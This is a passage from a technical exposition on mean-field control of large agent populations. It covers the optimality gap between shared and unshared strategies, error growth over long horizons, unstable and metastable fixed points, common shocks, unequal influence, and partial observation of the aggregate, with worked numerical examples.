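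The problem arises because the agents move simultaneously. In Cecchin's continuous-time model, two moves almost never happen at the same instant. If two robots wait at a fork and one happens to leave first, the other can observe the new aggregate and respond to it. In this model, agents that share one rule based on their own state and the aggregate can achieve the lowest cost possible under any strategy, including strategies that treat agents individually and use everyone's state. Each agent's control affects only its own running cost and rate of moving, so the optimisation splits into a separate problem for each agent, and agents in the same state have the same problem.

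### Measuring the gap by simulation

Because the general bounds are so loose, a designer who needs a number should compute or simulate the costs of two strategies at the intended population size, one from the mean-field program and one from the exact program with sharing. In a simulation, both strategies should face the same initial states and random draws, and the designer should average the difference between their costs over all runs. Comparing the simulated cost with the infinite model's prediction would measure the error in that prediction rather than the gap between the two strategies.

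Using the same random draws for both strategies matters because the gap is often much smaller than the random variation in costs. In the two-step example with 20 users, the total cost has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across runs, and the gap is 0.004. With independent draws, estimating the gap to within 10 percent (one standard error) would take about three million runs of each strategy. With common draws, around 50,000 runs would be enough, because the strategies give the same laws, and therefore identical costs, in about 96 percent of runs.

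With 200 users, the two strategies would probably never differ in 100,000 runs. In that case, the simulation could not estimate the gap, but it would show with 95 percent confidence that the strategies differ in fewer than about 3 runs in 100,000.

If the exact program has too many local states to solve, the designer can still simulate an informed team that looks up the mean-field program's laws at the actual aggregate instead of the forecast. This strategy may not be the best one with sharing, so the measured difference is only a lower estimate of the gap. The designer can often also solve the exact program for small populations and see how the gap changes with the population size n. If doubling n reduces the gap by about 30 percent, the forecast probably lies on or near a kink, and even a large team would gain noticeably from observing the aggregate. If doubling n halves the gap, the 1/n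 rate applies, and the designer can extrapolate to larger populations. A much faster fall suggests that the forecast is well inside a region where one law is best.

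## Long runs: when small errors grow until the estimate is wrong

The error bound for models with finitely many states contains the factor $1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}$, where $L$ limits how much an error in the aggregate can grow in one step. This factor divided by $\sqrt n$ goes to zero at any fixed time $t$ as the population size $n$ grows, but if $L$ is at least 1, it grows without limit as $t$ increases for any fixed $n$. A large enough population therefore stays close to the estimate up to any time chosen in advance, but any given population may eventually drift away from it.

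A simple copying rule shows this. Suppose that each agent holds one of two opinions and at every step adopts the opinion of one agent drawn at random. If half the agents start with opinion A, the estimate of its share stays at one half forever. The actual share has the same expected value, but chance moves it a little at every step, and nothing pulls it back. Eventually all agents hold the same opinion, with no other left to copy. From an even split among n agents, this takes about 1.4n steps on average, or 14,000 for 10,000 agents. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) proves that imitation eventually leads all agents to the same choice in a broad class of models in which one agent at a time reviews its choice.

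### Kurtz's theorem

The standard convergence result for such populations comes from Thomas Kurtz's *Solutions of Ordinary Differential Equations as Limits of Pure Jump Markov Processes* (1970). It applies to agents who change state one at a time, at random moments. When the population shares are x, a change of type $l$ happens at rate $n f(x,l)$ and moves the shares by $l/n$. The average direction of movement, or drift, is $F(x) = \sum_l l\,f(x,l)$, and the mean-field estimate solves

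$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x).$$

The version in *Fundamental Results on Fluid Approximations of Stochastic Process Algebra Models* (2010) requires F to be Lipschitz on bounded regions and the total size of the changes to stay finite there. If the initial shares converge to the equation's starting point, then for every fixed T, the largest distance between the actual shares and the estimate up to time T goes to zero with probability one.

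The theorem does not say how large n must be for a given T. Darling and Norris (2007), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, give an explicit bound. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the drift, and suppose that changes of size 1/n occur at a total rate of at most cn. If the population starts exactly at the estimate, their result becomes

$$\Pr\Big(\text{largest error up to } T > \varepsilon\Big) \le \frac{36\,c\,T e^{2KT}}{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

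The exponential factor comes from Gronwall's lemma. The error at any time is at most the accumulated noise plus K times the integral of all earlier errors. Because earlier errors add to later ones, the noise can be multiplied by up to $e^{KT}$. To keep the error below ε, the noise must stay below about $\varepsilon e^{-KT}$, and since noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the required population grows as $e^{2KT}$.

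With K = c = 1, keeping the error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability requires about 530,000 agents for T = 1, 8 billion for T = 5 and 350 trillion for T = 10. Benaïm and Weibull prove a sharper bound, showing that the probability of a large error falls exponentially with n. But the exponent also contains $e^{-2KT}$, so the guaranteed horizon still grows only with the logarithm of n.

These numbers describe the worst case. K measures how strongly the drift depends on the shares, but not whether this dependence makes errors grow or shrink. One of Darling and Norris's examples is a queue with unlimited servers, where customers arrive at rate n and each stays for one unit of time on average. If x is the number of customers divided by n, the drift is 1 − x, so K = 1 and the bound grows exponentially with T. But a surplus of customers shrinks, because customers leave at a higher rate when more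 are present. If the queue starts with n customers, the standard deviation of x never exceeds $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for n = 10,000, however long the system runs.

### An average that becomes unstable without observation

For teams with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, we can calculate exactly how errors grow. Take the earlier example and let the population average also push every agent's state:

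$$x_{t+1}^i = x_t^i + u_t^i + 0.7\,\bar x_t + w_t^i.$$

The cost and the gain on deviations (−0.618) are the same as before, but the gain on the average changes from −0.854 to −1.501. Agents who observe an error of 1 in the average therefore reduce it to 1.7 − 1.501 = 0.199 in one step.

Agents who do not observe the average respond to the same error with the gain for deviations. It becomes

$$1 + 0.7 - 0.618 = 1.082,$$

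so each step makes the error 8 percent larger. The forecast gives no sign of this. Its own recursion multiplies the estimate by 0.199, because the agents respond to the predicted part of the average with the correct gain. A designer who looks only at the forecast will see an average that quickly settles at zero.

If all agents start at zero and their noise has variance $s^2$, the variance of the average after t steps is

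$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1.082^{2t}-1}{1.082^2-1}.$$

This reaches $s^2$, the variance of a single agent's noise, after about 33 steps with 1,000 agents and 77 steps with a million. Each tenfold increase in the population adds fewer than 15 steps.

The loss grows in the same way. The table gives total costs in units of $s^2$, starting from zero:

| Steps | Best cost with sharing | Performance gap, 1,000 agents | Performance gap, 1,000,000 agents |
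|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 46 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 79 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 160 | 1.3 million | 1,300 |

Arabneydi and Mahajan's bound of order T/n does not apply here, because the future loss from an unobserved error grows by about 17 percent with each step added to the horizon.

Arabneydi and colleagues rule out such cases with a stability condition. For a single average, the condition applies to the number $A + D + (B+E)L$, where L is the gain on deviations. For several averages, it applies to the matrix that multiplies the vector of their errors at each step when the agents apply L to everything. The model moves in discrete steps, so errors die out if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have absolute values below 1. But the paper requires the matrix to be "Hurwitz", which normally means that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. That is the right condition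 in continuous time, the setting of Arabneydi and Aghdam's *Deep Structured Teams with Linear Quadratic Model*.

The paper supports this reading when it notes that the condition always holds if agents do not affect one another's dynamics. In the original example, the number without the coupling of 0.7 is 0.382, which is positive, yet errors shrink by more than half at each step.

A team that fails the condition can sometimes reduce errors in the average without observing it, by having each agent respond more strongly to its own state. The gain of −0.618 is optimal for deviations, but with a gain of −0.76, an error in the average shrinks to 94 percent of its size at each step. For 1,000 agents, the long-run cost is then $1.72s^2$ per step, about 6 percent more than with sharing. Part of this loss remains even in very large populations, because any constant gain that stabilises the average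 must be stronger than −0.7, which raises the cost of deviations by at least 1.2 percent.

Discounting later costs may not help either, because it also makes agents correct their states less strongly. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gain on deviations weakens to −0.554 and errors grow by 14.6 percent per step. The squared errors grow by 31 percent per step, which outweighs the discount, so the total expected loss is infinite. The loss is finite with a discount factor of 0.7.

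### An unstable balance

With finitely many states, an error cannot grow forever, but it can grow until the estimate is useless. Suppose that each agent draws three agents at random and adopts the majority opinion among them. If m is the share with opinion A, the chance of drawing three such agents is $m^3$ and the chance of drawing exactly two is $3m^2(1-m)$. The next estimate is therefore

$$m' = m^3 + 3m^2(1-m) = 3m^2 - 2m^3.$$

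Starting from m = 1/2, the formula gives 1/2 again, so the estimate stays there. But the formula's slope at 1/2 is 1.5, so a small majority's margin above 1/2 grows by about half at each step.

A population of 10,000 does not stay balanced for long. Even if it starts with exactly 5,000 agents on each side, the random draws in the first step produce a typical difference of 50 agents from an even split. If 5,050 agents hold opinion A and no further noise intervenes, the majority develops as follows:

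| Steps later | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with opinion A | 50.5% | 53.8% | 62.6% | 76.5% | 94.7% | 99.98% |

Within about 15 steps, almost everyone agrees. A population 100 times larger would delay this by fewer than six steps.

Since the two opinions are equally likely to win, the expected share stays at exactly 1/2. The estimate is therefore correct as an average over many runs but wrong in almost every run. Suppose the team faced a penalty of 15 times the squared difference between the share and 1/2, like the service company's penalty for a mismatch with its server. The infinite model would predict a penalty of zero, but the actual penalty would soon be close to 3.75 per step.

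Benaïm and Weibull prove that if the initial shares converge to a fixed point as n grows, even an unstable one, the time the population takes to leave that point's neighbourhood goes to infinity. In the example, this time grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Their results also show that if the population starts at a small fixed distance from an unstable point, the departure time stays bounded as n grows.

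The slope at a fixed point largely determines how long the estimate remains useful. With a slope of 1.5, the horizon grows with log n. When each agent copies a single agent, the slope is exactly 1, so errors add up but are not amplified, and the horizon is proportional to n. When the slope is between −1 and 1, the population keeps returning to the fixed point, and a large departure requires a very unlikely series of random events.

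### Rare jumps between stable points

The majority rule has stable points at 0 and 1, and a population that reaches either can never leave it. If each agent instead has a probability q of ignoring the others and tossing a coin to choose its opinion, the slope at 1/2 falls to 1.5(1 − q). When q is above 1/3, the even split becomes stable, so a designer could use random choices to maintain it. When q is 0.1, the even split remains unstable and the stable points are at shares of 0.059 and 0.941.

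A population near 0.941 normally stays there. With 100 agents reviewing their opinions one at a time, the standard deviation around this point is about 0.028. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) proves that a Gaussian description of the fluctuations remains accurate over very long periods for a broad class of such populations. But the agents' coin tosses and random draws will eventually favour the other opinion for long enough to carry the population past 1/2.

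Benaïm and Weibull explain why the population takes so long to leave a region around the stable point. They divide time into intervals long enough for the drift to bring the population well back inside the region. To leave, the population must deviate from its predicted path by more than some fixed distance during at least one interval. The probability of this in any one interval is at most a constant times $e^{-\kappa n}$, for some positive κ. Over t intervals, the probability is therefore at most about t times as large, which remains small until t is exponentially large in n.

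In the example with q = 0.1, the population takes about $27e^{0.1095n}$ rounds on average to reach the other stable point, according to the standard approximation for processes that change by one agent at a time. A round is n reviews, so each agent reviews its opinion once per round on average.

| Agents | Average rounds before a jump | Time, at one round per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,400 | under 2 hours |
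| 100 | 1.5 million | 18 days |
| 200 | 90 billion | 2,800 years |

For 200 agents, the jumps are irrelevant to almost any practical decision. The greater danger is that the population goes to the wrong stable point at the start. Suppose each agent initially holds opinion A with probability 0.55. The estimate rises to 0.941, but in about 30 percent of runs with 100 agents, early fluctuations take the population to the other stable point. With 10,000 agents, this almost never happens.

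Jumps do matter for an objective averaged over an infinite time. Here the population spends half its time near each stable point, while the estimate stays at one of them forever. If one point is harder to leave than the other, a large population spends nearly all its time near it, wherever it started. For example, if the exponents for leaving two points were 0.11n and 0.10n, 1,000 agents would spend about 22,000 times as long near the first. Benaïm and Weibull prove a general version based on the rate at which a path's probability falls as n grows. If this rate is higher for leaving a stable point than for reaching it from anywhere else, the share of time spent near that point approaches one. They also warn that these rates are generally difficult to compute.

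### When the long-run distribution concentrates on a fixed point

Many designers estimate the state of a long-running system by using a fixed point of the recursion instead of computing the whole path. Benaïm and Le Boudec (2011), in *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime*, show when this is justified. They consider a finite population's stationary distribution, which is a distribution over aggregates that stays the same from one step to the next. They assume only that the population converges to the estimate at each fixed time, from any converging sequence of starting points, and that its expected future depends continuously on its present state.

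Under these assumptions, any limit of the stationary distributions as n grows must be unchanged by the mean-field recursion. The proof starts n agents from a stationary distribution and runs the population for a fixed time t. The distribution stays the same by definition, while for large n the population moves almost as the estimate does. The recursion must therefore leave the limiting distribution unchanged. Because the argument uses only one fixed t at a time, a finite-horizon result is enough to prove this result about the long run.

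If the recursion is continuous and leads to the same point from every starting distribution, it leaves only one distribution unchanged, and the population concentrates on that point. Benaïm and Le Boudec also require that the stationary distributions do not spread out to infinity, which always holds with finitely many local states. Under the constant laws for the service company, for example, every starting share leads to the same long-run share, so the designer can safely use that share.

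Having only one fixed point is not enough. Suppose that each agent now adopts the opposite of the majority among three randomly drawn agents. The recursion is

$$m' = 1 - 3m^2 + 2m^3,$$

and its only fixed point is 1/2. The slope there is −1.5, so a majority for A becomes a larger majority against A in the next step. Eventually all agents switch back and forth together. The share alternates between 0 and 1, and its long-run average equals the fixed point even though the population is never near it.

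This cycle depends on the agents moving simultaneously. If one agent at a time reviews its opinion, the others can respond to the new aggregate before the majority has been reversed, and the balance at 1/2 is stable. The timing of decisions can therefore determine whether a fixed point is a good estimate. Cycles can also occur in continuous time. Benaïm and Le Boudec cite a network model by Bordenave, McDonald and Proutière that has a single limit point if its parameters meet certain restrictions, but may otherwise have cycles. If those cycles are the only states to which the recursion keeps returning, Benaïm and Le Boudec's theorem implies that the population spends almost all its time near them.

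### Checking a plan before a long run

The most direct check is to calculate the slope of the recursion at each point of the predicted path. The designer must hold the stored local laws fixed, because agents who cannot see an error will not change their laws in response to it. In the linear example, this gives the correct factor of 1.082, whereas differentiating the recursion for the forecast gives 0.199. The product of the slopes up to a given step shows how much an initial error will have grown or shrunk by then.

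The variance recursion from the refined approximation also includes the noise added at each step. The estimate becomes unreliable when the resulting standard deviation of the share approaches the largest error the team can tolerate, such as the distance to a share at which the best law changes. For the majority rule with 10,000 agents and a tolerance of 0.1, this happens after about eight steps.

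When there are more than two local states, the slope becomes a matrix, and the eigenvalues that matter are those for changes that keep the shares summing to one. At a fixed point, if these eigenvalues are inside the unit circle, small errors eventually fade, but the errors may grow first. Suppose two averages have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, which become $0.5e_1 + 10e_2$ and $0.5e_2$ at the next step. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet an error of 1 in the second average adds 10 to the error in the first at the next step. On a moving path, the matrix changes from step to step, so the designer needs to multiply the matrices together instead of checking each one separately.

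Slopes describe only small errors, so it also helps to run the recursion from several starting points, again with the stored laws. For 10,000 agents and an expected share of 1/2, shares of 0.49 and 0.51 are two standard deviations away and could easily occur. Under the majority rule, these two starts lead to opposite outcomes, which a single run from 0.50 would not show.

Simulations of small populations can reveal problems sooner than simulations of large ones. In the linear example, a problem that would appear after 77 steps with a million agents appears after 33 steps with 1,000. Small populations also jump between stable points often enough that a simulation can measure the average time between jumps. If the logarithm of this time increases linearly with n, the designer can extrapolate it to the intended population.

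Finally, the designer can look for all the fixed points of the recursion. With two local states, the designer can plot the next share against the current one and find the fixed points where the curve crosses the diagonal. If several fixed points are stable, the designer must check which one the population is likely to reach. Even with a single fixed point, the recursion may cycle. If the estimate fails these checks, the designer can shorten the horizon, choose local laws that keep errors small, or correct the estimate with occasional observations of the aggregate.

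## When the population does not average out: common shocks and unequal influence

A larger population delays the point at which growing errors in the aggregate make the estimate fail, but adding agents does not improve the estimate once the population is large if the aggregate stays random in the large-population limit. The law of large numbers requires the agents' fluctuations to be independent and each agent to contribute only a small part of the average. A variable that affects all agents breaks the first requirement, and a very influential agent breaks the second.

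### Coins that share an unknown bias

Suppose that each of the service company's users starts with an open request with probability 0.7 on quiet days and 0.9 on busy days, and that both kinds of day are equally common. The overall probability is still 0.8. Given the kind of day, the users are independent, but one user's request makes a busy day more likely, and so makes other requests more likely too. The covariance between any two users equals the variance of the shared probability, which is 0.01. The variance of the share d is therefore

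$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{0.15}{n} + 0.01,$$

where 0.15 is the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.104 for 200 users and still 0.100 for 10,000. As n grows, the share approaches 0.7 on some days and 0.9 on others, but never the estimate of 0.8.

These users behave like coins with the same unknown bias. They are exchangeable but not independent. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this structure. There is a distribution η over biases such that any particular sequence of k results containing h ones has probability

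$$\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^{k-h}\,\eta(dp).$$

The average converges to the bias p, which is random unless η puts all its weight on one value. Exchangeability therefore guarantees that the average has a limit, but not that anyone can compute it in advance.

The theorem can fail for finite groups. Yüksel (2024), in *Equivalence between Controlling a Large Population and a Representative Agent*, gives an example with two variables, exactly one of which is 1, with both arrangements equally likely. If they were independent given a shared bias p, the probability of two ones would be the average of p², and that of two zeros would be the average of (1 − p)². Both probabilities are zero here, so p would have to be 0 and 1 at once. Such negative dependence makes the average easier to predict. It must weaken as an exchangeable population grows, because the variance of the average would otherwise become negative.

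A random limit makes the plan worse only in some cases. In the two-step service example, the best first law is the same for shares of 0.7 and 0.9, so a large team would gain nothing from knowing which share it faces. If the two shares were 0.6 and 1, an informed team would use the outside supplier for everyone in the first step on both kinds of day. The fixed plan would then lose about 0.077 on average over the two steps, regardless of the number of users.

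### A common shock in the dynamics

In the linear example, let a shock $v_t$ with mean zero and variance c² strike all agents at each step, independently of the individual noise:

$$x_{t+1}^i = x_t^i + u_t^i + w_t^i + v_t.$$

The shock cancels when we subtract the average from an agent's state, so the deviations behave as before. The noise in the average is now $v_t + \bar{w}_t$, with variance $c^2 + s^2/n$. The exact formula for the loss still applies and gives a long-run loss per step of

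$$\frac{c^2 + s^2/n}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

If the standard deviation of the common shock is a tenth of that of the individual noise, the losses are as follows, in units of $s^2$:

| Agents | Loss without the shock | Loss with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0447 | 0.0492 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.0045 |

Once n exceeds $s^2/c^2$, which is 100 here, the shock causes most of the loss. A million agents with the shock lose as much as 100 agents without it.

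The loss is modest in this example because agents who do not recognise a common shock still respond to it as if it were individual noise. The best cost with sharing also rises with the shock, by 5.854c², so the loss is at most 7.6 percent of that cost for a shock of any size. The situation is worse if the average also pushes every agent's state with the coefficient of 0.7 from the earlier unstable example. With this shock, the variance of the average reaches $s^2$ within 19 steps for any population size. Without it, the variance took 77 steps to reach that level with a million agents.

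### The conditional mean field

Someone who observes the shocks can still predict the average of a large population. The prediction is the conditional mean field, the value or distribution that the aggregate would have in an infinite population given the shocks so far. In the linear example, it follows

$$m_{t+1} = 0.146\,m_t + v_t.$$

Before the system starts, $m_t$ is random, but an agent that has seen every shock up to time $t$ can compute it exactly. If all agents use $m_t$ in place of the average, the only remaining error comes from individual noise, and the loss returns to $s^2/(\sqrt{5}\,n)$. The agents can do this without any information about one another. If the shock is a heat wave, for example, a thermometer could be enough to observe it.

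*Optimal control of mean-field limit of multiagent systems* (La Scala, 2025) explains why this works, using a model in which a few herders steer a large herd. A disturbance from the environment affects every animal, so their movements stay correlated however large the herd is. Given the disturbance's path, it is a known term in each animal's equation, and the animals are independent in the limit of an infinitely large herd. Probabilists call this conditional propagation of chaos. Carmona and Laurière prove a discrete-time version for a fixed policy. Under the same continuity condition as before, the actual distribution converges to the conditional distribution with probability one.

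With finitely many local states, the forecast recursion gains another input, the shock z. In Carmona and Laurière's cybersecurity example, z is the intensity of an attack on all the computers. Each computer's individual chance of infection averages out, but the intensity shifts the share in every state at once. The dynamic program must therefore average over the shocks:

$$V(m) = \min_\gamma \Big\{\ell(m,\gamma) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(F(m,\gamma,z))\big]\Big\}.$$

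If the shock takes one of two values at each step, there are 1,024 possible forecasts after ten steps. Each agent stores a table that gives the local law for each forecast, instead of a single sequence of local laws, and updates the forecast as the shocks occur.

Randomised decisions can also act as common shocks. The results average out if each agent tosses its own coin, but not if a planner tosses one coin to choose a law for everyone. Agents then have to know the result of that toss to compute the conditional mean field.

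Some common shocks average out over time instead of across agents. *Fast and slow mean-field games* (2026) shows that a model without common noise gives approximate equilibria when the noise enters only through a rapidly changing component with a stable long-run distribution. Similarly, if the shock in one step of the linear example is the average of 100 independent disturbances, its variance is a hundredth of each disturbance's variance.

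### What an agent can infer from its own state

An agent that cannot observe the shock still has some evidence about it. It knows its previous state and action, so it can calculate

$$x_{t+1}^i - x_t^i - u_t^i = v_t + w_t^i.$$

It sees only the sum of the two disturbances. The best linear estimate of the common part is

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{c^2}{c^2+s^2}\,(v_t + w_t^i).$$

If c is a tenth of s, the weight is about 1 percent, so an agent that sees its state jump by 1 should attribute about 0.01 of the jump to the common shock. Its uncertainty about the shock barely changes. If c equals s, the weight is one half.

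The same weight determines how strongly an agent should respond to its own state. Call it ρ, and suppose that all agents in a very large population use the same linear rule. The rule treats common and individual disturbances identically, so a fraction ρ of the variance of each agent's state is common to everyone. The variance of the average is therefore ρ times the variance of one state, and the term $4\bar{x}^2$ adds 4ρ to the weight on an agent's own squared state. The best linear rule comes from the agent's own Riccati equation with Q = 1 + 4ρ instead of 1. The table gives the resulting long-run costs in units of $s^2$:

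| c²/s² | Weight ρ | Sharing | Best linear rule without sharing | Mean-field strategy | Part of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.6766 | 1.6809 | 1.6810 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.203 | 2.237 | 2.248 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.472 | 7.583 | 7.919 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 60.16 | 60.30 | 64.63 | 97% |

If the shock is much larger than the individual noise, an agent can infer it almost exactly from its own state and avoid nearly all the loss. If the shock is small, the agent's own state helps very little. The loss in the first row is also small, but it would be larger if the average had more weight in the cost.

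Remembering earlier states does not help here because each step brings a new shock, but it would help if the common variable persisted. Suppose an agent sees k independent draws that share a common value. The common value has variance c², and each draw has variance s² around it. The weight on the draws' average is then $kc^2/(kc^2+s^2)$. For the quiet and busy days, c² is 0.01 and s² is 0.15, so a single user's status has a weight of 1/16. It moves the expected share from 0.8 to 0.8125 if the user has a request and to 0.75 if not. Fifteen draws from the same day would raise the weight to one half.

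### Who observes the shock in the convergence theorems

Most convergence theorems with common shocks assume that the decision makers observe the shock or have enough information to infer it. These theorems justify using a mean field conditional on the shock, but not replacing a random aggregate with a fixed forecast.

*Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (Bouchard and Tan, 2025) studies a planner who sends the same instruction to every agent, as a government does when it sets a tax rate. With finitely many agents, the planner observes everyone's state and the common noise. In the limit, the instruction depends only on the common noise, because the individual noises average out and a single instruction cannot respond to them separately. Under general conditions, the best value the planner can achieve with n agents converges to the best value in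 the limit. The difference between them is of order 1/n when volatility is constant, the coefficients are smooth and the reward is strictly concave in the instruction. La Scala also proves that the optimal controls converge, for herders who observe the common noise and the distribution of the herd, but does not give a convergence rate for the optimal cost.

Theorems about games make similar assumptions. They concern Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In Si and Shi's *General Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Stochastic Differential Game with Common Noise* (2025), agents observe the common noise and their own individual noise. If all agents follow the limiting strategy, none can gain more than order $1/\sqrt n$ by deviating, even with information about every other agent. In *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*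 (2025), Jackson and Mészáros prove convergence rates for two versions of a game, one where agents observe all the noises, including the common one, and one where they observe everyone's state.

In other work, agents observe their own states imperfectly. In a problem from *The lifted functional approach to mean field games with common noise* (2023), they still know the common noise. In *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025), they receive a public signal about the common noise along with their private observations.

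Even an agent that knew every common shock might be unable to compute the population's distribution. Lacker and Le Flem (2021), in *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise*, let the agents observe all states and do not require a unique equilibrium. They prove that the limits of approximate equilibria, as the number of agents grows, are "weak" equilibria, in which the distribution can depend on randomness beyond the common noise.

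Two results cover agents who do not observe the common variable. In Yüksel's static version, each agent receives one observation, and the observations are independent given that variable. Under continuity and compactness conditions, there is a rule that is optimal in an infinite population, and nearly optimal in a large one, when all agents follow it and randomise independently. The proof uses de Finetti's theorem to write any exchangeable team strategy in an infinite population as a random choice among such rules. The strategy's expected cost is an average of the rules' expected costs, so at least one rule does no worse than the strategy.

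In *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, Bayraktar and Kara (2026) let the hidden state change over time in response to the distribution of the agents' actions. Each agent remembers its own noisy observations and past actions. The rule that is optimal for an infinite population loses at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$ in a population of $n$ agents, but the constant grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory. If a unit change in the hidden state changes the next state by at most 0.5 and the observation probabilities by at most 1, the bound on each step's loss roughly doubles from one step to the next.

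These two results compare a strategy to the best one available *without* sharing, so they are consistent with the persistent loss in the linear example, which is measured against the best strategy *with* sharing. When c is a tenth of s, the best linear rule without sharing still has a cost 0.0043$s^2$ higher than with sharing in an infinite population. The theorems show that a large team can use its private information almost as well as possible, but that information may not be enough to do as well as a team that shares.

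### Unequal influence

Even independent agents may not average out if some of them have much more influence than others. Suppose the aggregate is $y = \sum_i a_i x^i$, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and that the agents' states are independent with variance σ². Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

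The effective population size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally weighted agents whose average would have the same variance as the actual weighted average. If one agent has a weight of 0.1 and the others share the rest equally, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 71 for 200 agents, 92.5 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. It can never reach 100, because it is the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights, and the influential agent alone contributes 0.01 to that sum.

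More generally, if the largest weight is a, the effective size lies between 1/a and 1/a². The aggregate therefore becomes predictable if and only if the largest weight goes to zero, which can happen very slowly as the population grows. If each agent's weight is inversely proportional to its rank, a million agents have an effective size of only 126.

The scaling of the weights can hide this problem. Arabneydi and Aghdam scale them so that their squares average to one, which makes the variance of the weighted average σ²/n however unequal the weights are. But if the cost contains $4y^2$, rewriting that term using their weighted average multiplies its coefficient by $n/n_{\text{eff}}$. If one agent's weight in $y$ stays at 0.1 as n grows, the new coefficient grows with n, which violates a condition for the loss to shrink as 1/n.

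An influential agent can often prevent most of the loss itself, because it observes its own state. In the linear example without common shocks, replace $4\bar{x}^2$ with $4y^2$ and give one of 10,000 agents a weight of 0.1. If all agents use the gain of −0.618, the loss is 0.0069$s^2$ per step, about 150 times as much as with equal weights. The influential agent should instead use a gain of −0.998, which cancels almost all of its own state at every step. This reduces the loss to 0.00006$s^2$, provided the designer treats the agent as a separate group with its own law. (If the other agents can observe its state, they can respond to it too.)

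### Looking for a floor

To check whether the population averages out, a designer can simulate several population sizes and plot the variance of the average against n. If the agents are independent and equally weighted, multiplying n by ten divides the variance by ten. A common shock or an agent with a fixed weight creates a floor. For a common shock with c² = 0.01$s^2$, the variances of the average disturbance in one step are as follows, in units of $s^2$:

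| Agents | Independent noise only | With the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

In this example, plotting the variance against 1/n instead gives a straight line whose intercept is the floor. With 200 runs at each population size, each variance estimate has a standard error of about 10 percent.

The designer must measure the variance of the population average across runs and draw new common shocks for each run. The spread among agents within one run does not reflect the common shock, because the shock moves them all by the same amount. With 1,000 agents, dividing the within-run variance by n would give 0.001$s^2$, when the true value is 11 times larger.

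The designer of a real system usually cannot change the population size, but can average the disturbances of random subsets of agents and see how the variance of that average over time depends on subset size. Subtracting the forecast first is important because predictable changes can otherwise look like shocks.

Splitting the population into two random halves helps identify the cause of a floor. If the agents are independent, the averages of the two halves are uncorrelated, even when some agents have much larger weights. With a common shock, the covariance between the unweighted averages is c² at any population size. For 200 agents and the shock in the table, the correlation is 0.5, which a few dozen runs are enough to detect. If the halves are correlated, the designer should look for a shared cause that the agents could observe. If they are uncorrelated but the floor remains, the designer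 should look for influential agents and give them their own laws.

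## Adding observations of the aggregate: some groups, noisy reports, samples

When the forecast alone is not good enough, a team can add information about the aggregate, which need not be complete at every step. The team can observe some groups and forecast the rest, receive noisy or occasional reports, or sample a few agents. How much any of these helps depends on how inaccurate the forecast would otherwise be.

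In the linear example, if all agents use the same estimate of the average, the earlier calculation gives a loss per step of 0.382 times the variance of the estimate's error. For a million independent agents, this loss is so small that removing it by observing the average exactly would hardly justify a million messages. If the agents are also subject to a common shock with a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual noise, exact observation removes about 10,000 times as much loss.

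### Observing some groups and forecasting the others

For partial sharing, Arabneydi and Aghdam combine the observed aggregates with mean-field estimates for the other groups and call the result a mixed state. For group g, its entry is

$$p_t^g = \begin{cases} d_t^g & \text{if the agents observe group } g,\\ m_t^g & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the service company has 10 business clients, whose requests it counts at every step, and 200 households, whose requests it does not count. If 7 businesses have open requests and the household forecast is 0.8, the mixed state is (0.7, 0.8). The controllers look up the local laws for this pair. If households without a request get the discount and the others get the flat rate, the household forecast moves to 0.12 + 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.744. At the next step, the company counts 6 open business requests, so the mixed state becomes (0.6, 0.744).

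The dynamic program has the same form as before, but it now averages over the possible next values of the observed aggregates, here the 11 possible shares of businesses. The household forecast is no longer fixed in advance, because the laws for households can depend on what the businesses do. All controllers still compute the same forecast, since they receive the same counts.

Arabneydi and Aghdam assume that the aggregates of unobserved groups do not affect the dynamics of observed ones. In the example, households must not influence how often businesses make requests, although businesses may influence households. Without this assumption, the program would predict the businesses' behaviour from the estimated share of households, when it depends on the true share. The businesses' requests would also contain information about the households that the mixed state leaves out.

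Arabneydi and Mahajan do not need this assumption for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Their agents replace the entries for observed groups with the true averages at every step and use the gains from the problem with full sharing. If a hidden group affects an observed one, the unexplained change in the observed average acts as a noisy measurement of the hidden average from one step earlier. Their strategy does not use this measurement, but the loss still shrinks as T/n. For a continuous-time version of the linear model, Arabneydi and Aghdam propose two filters that estimate the unobserved groups, one based on the finite population and one on the infinite population. They prove that the loss under either filter goes to zero as the population grows.

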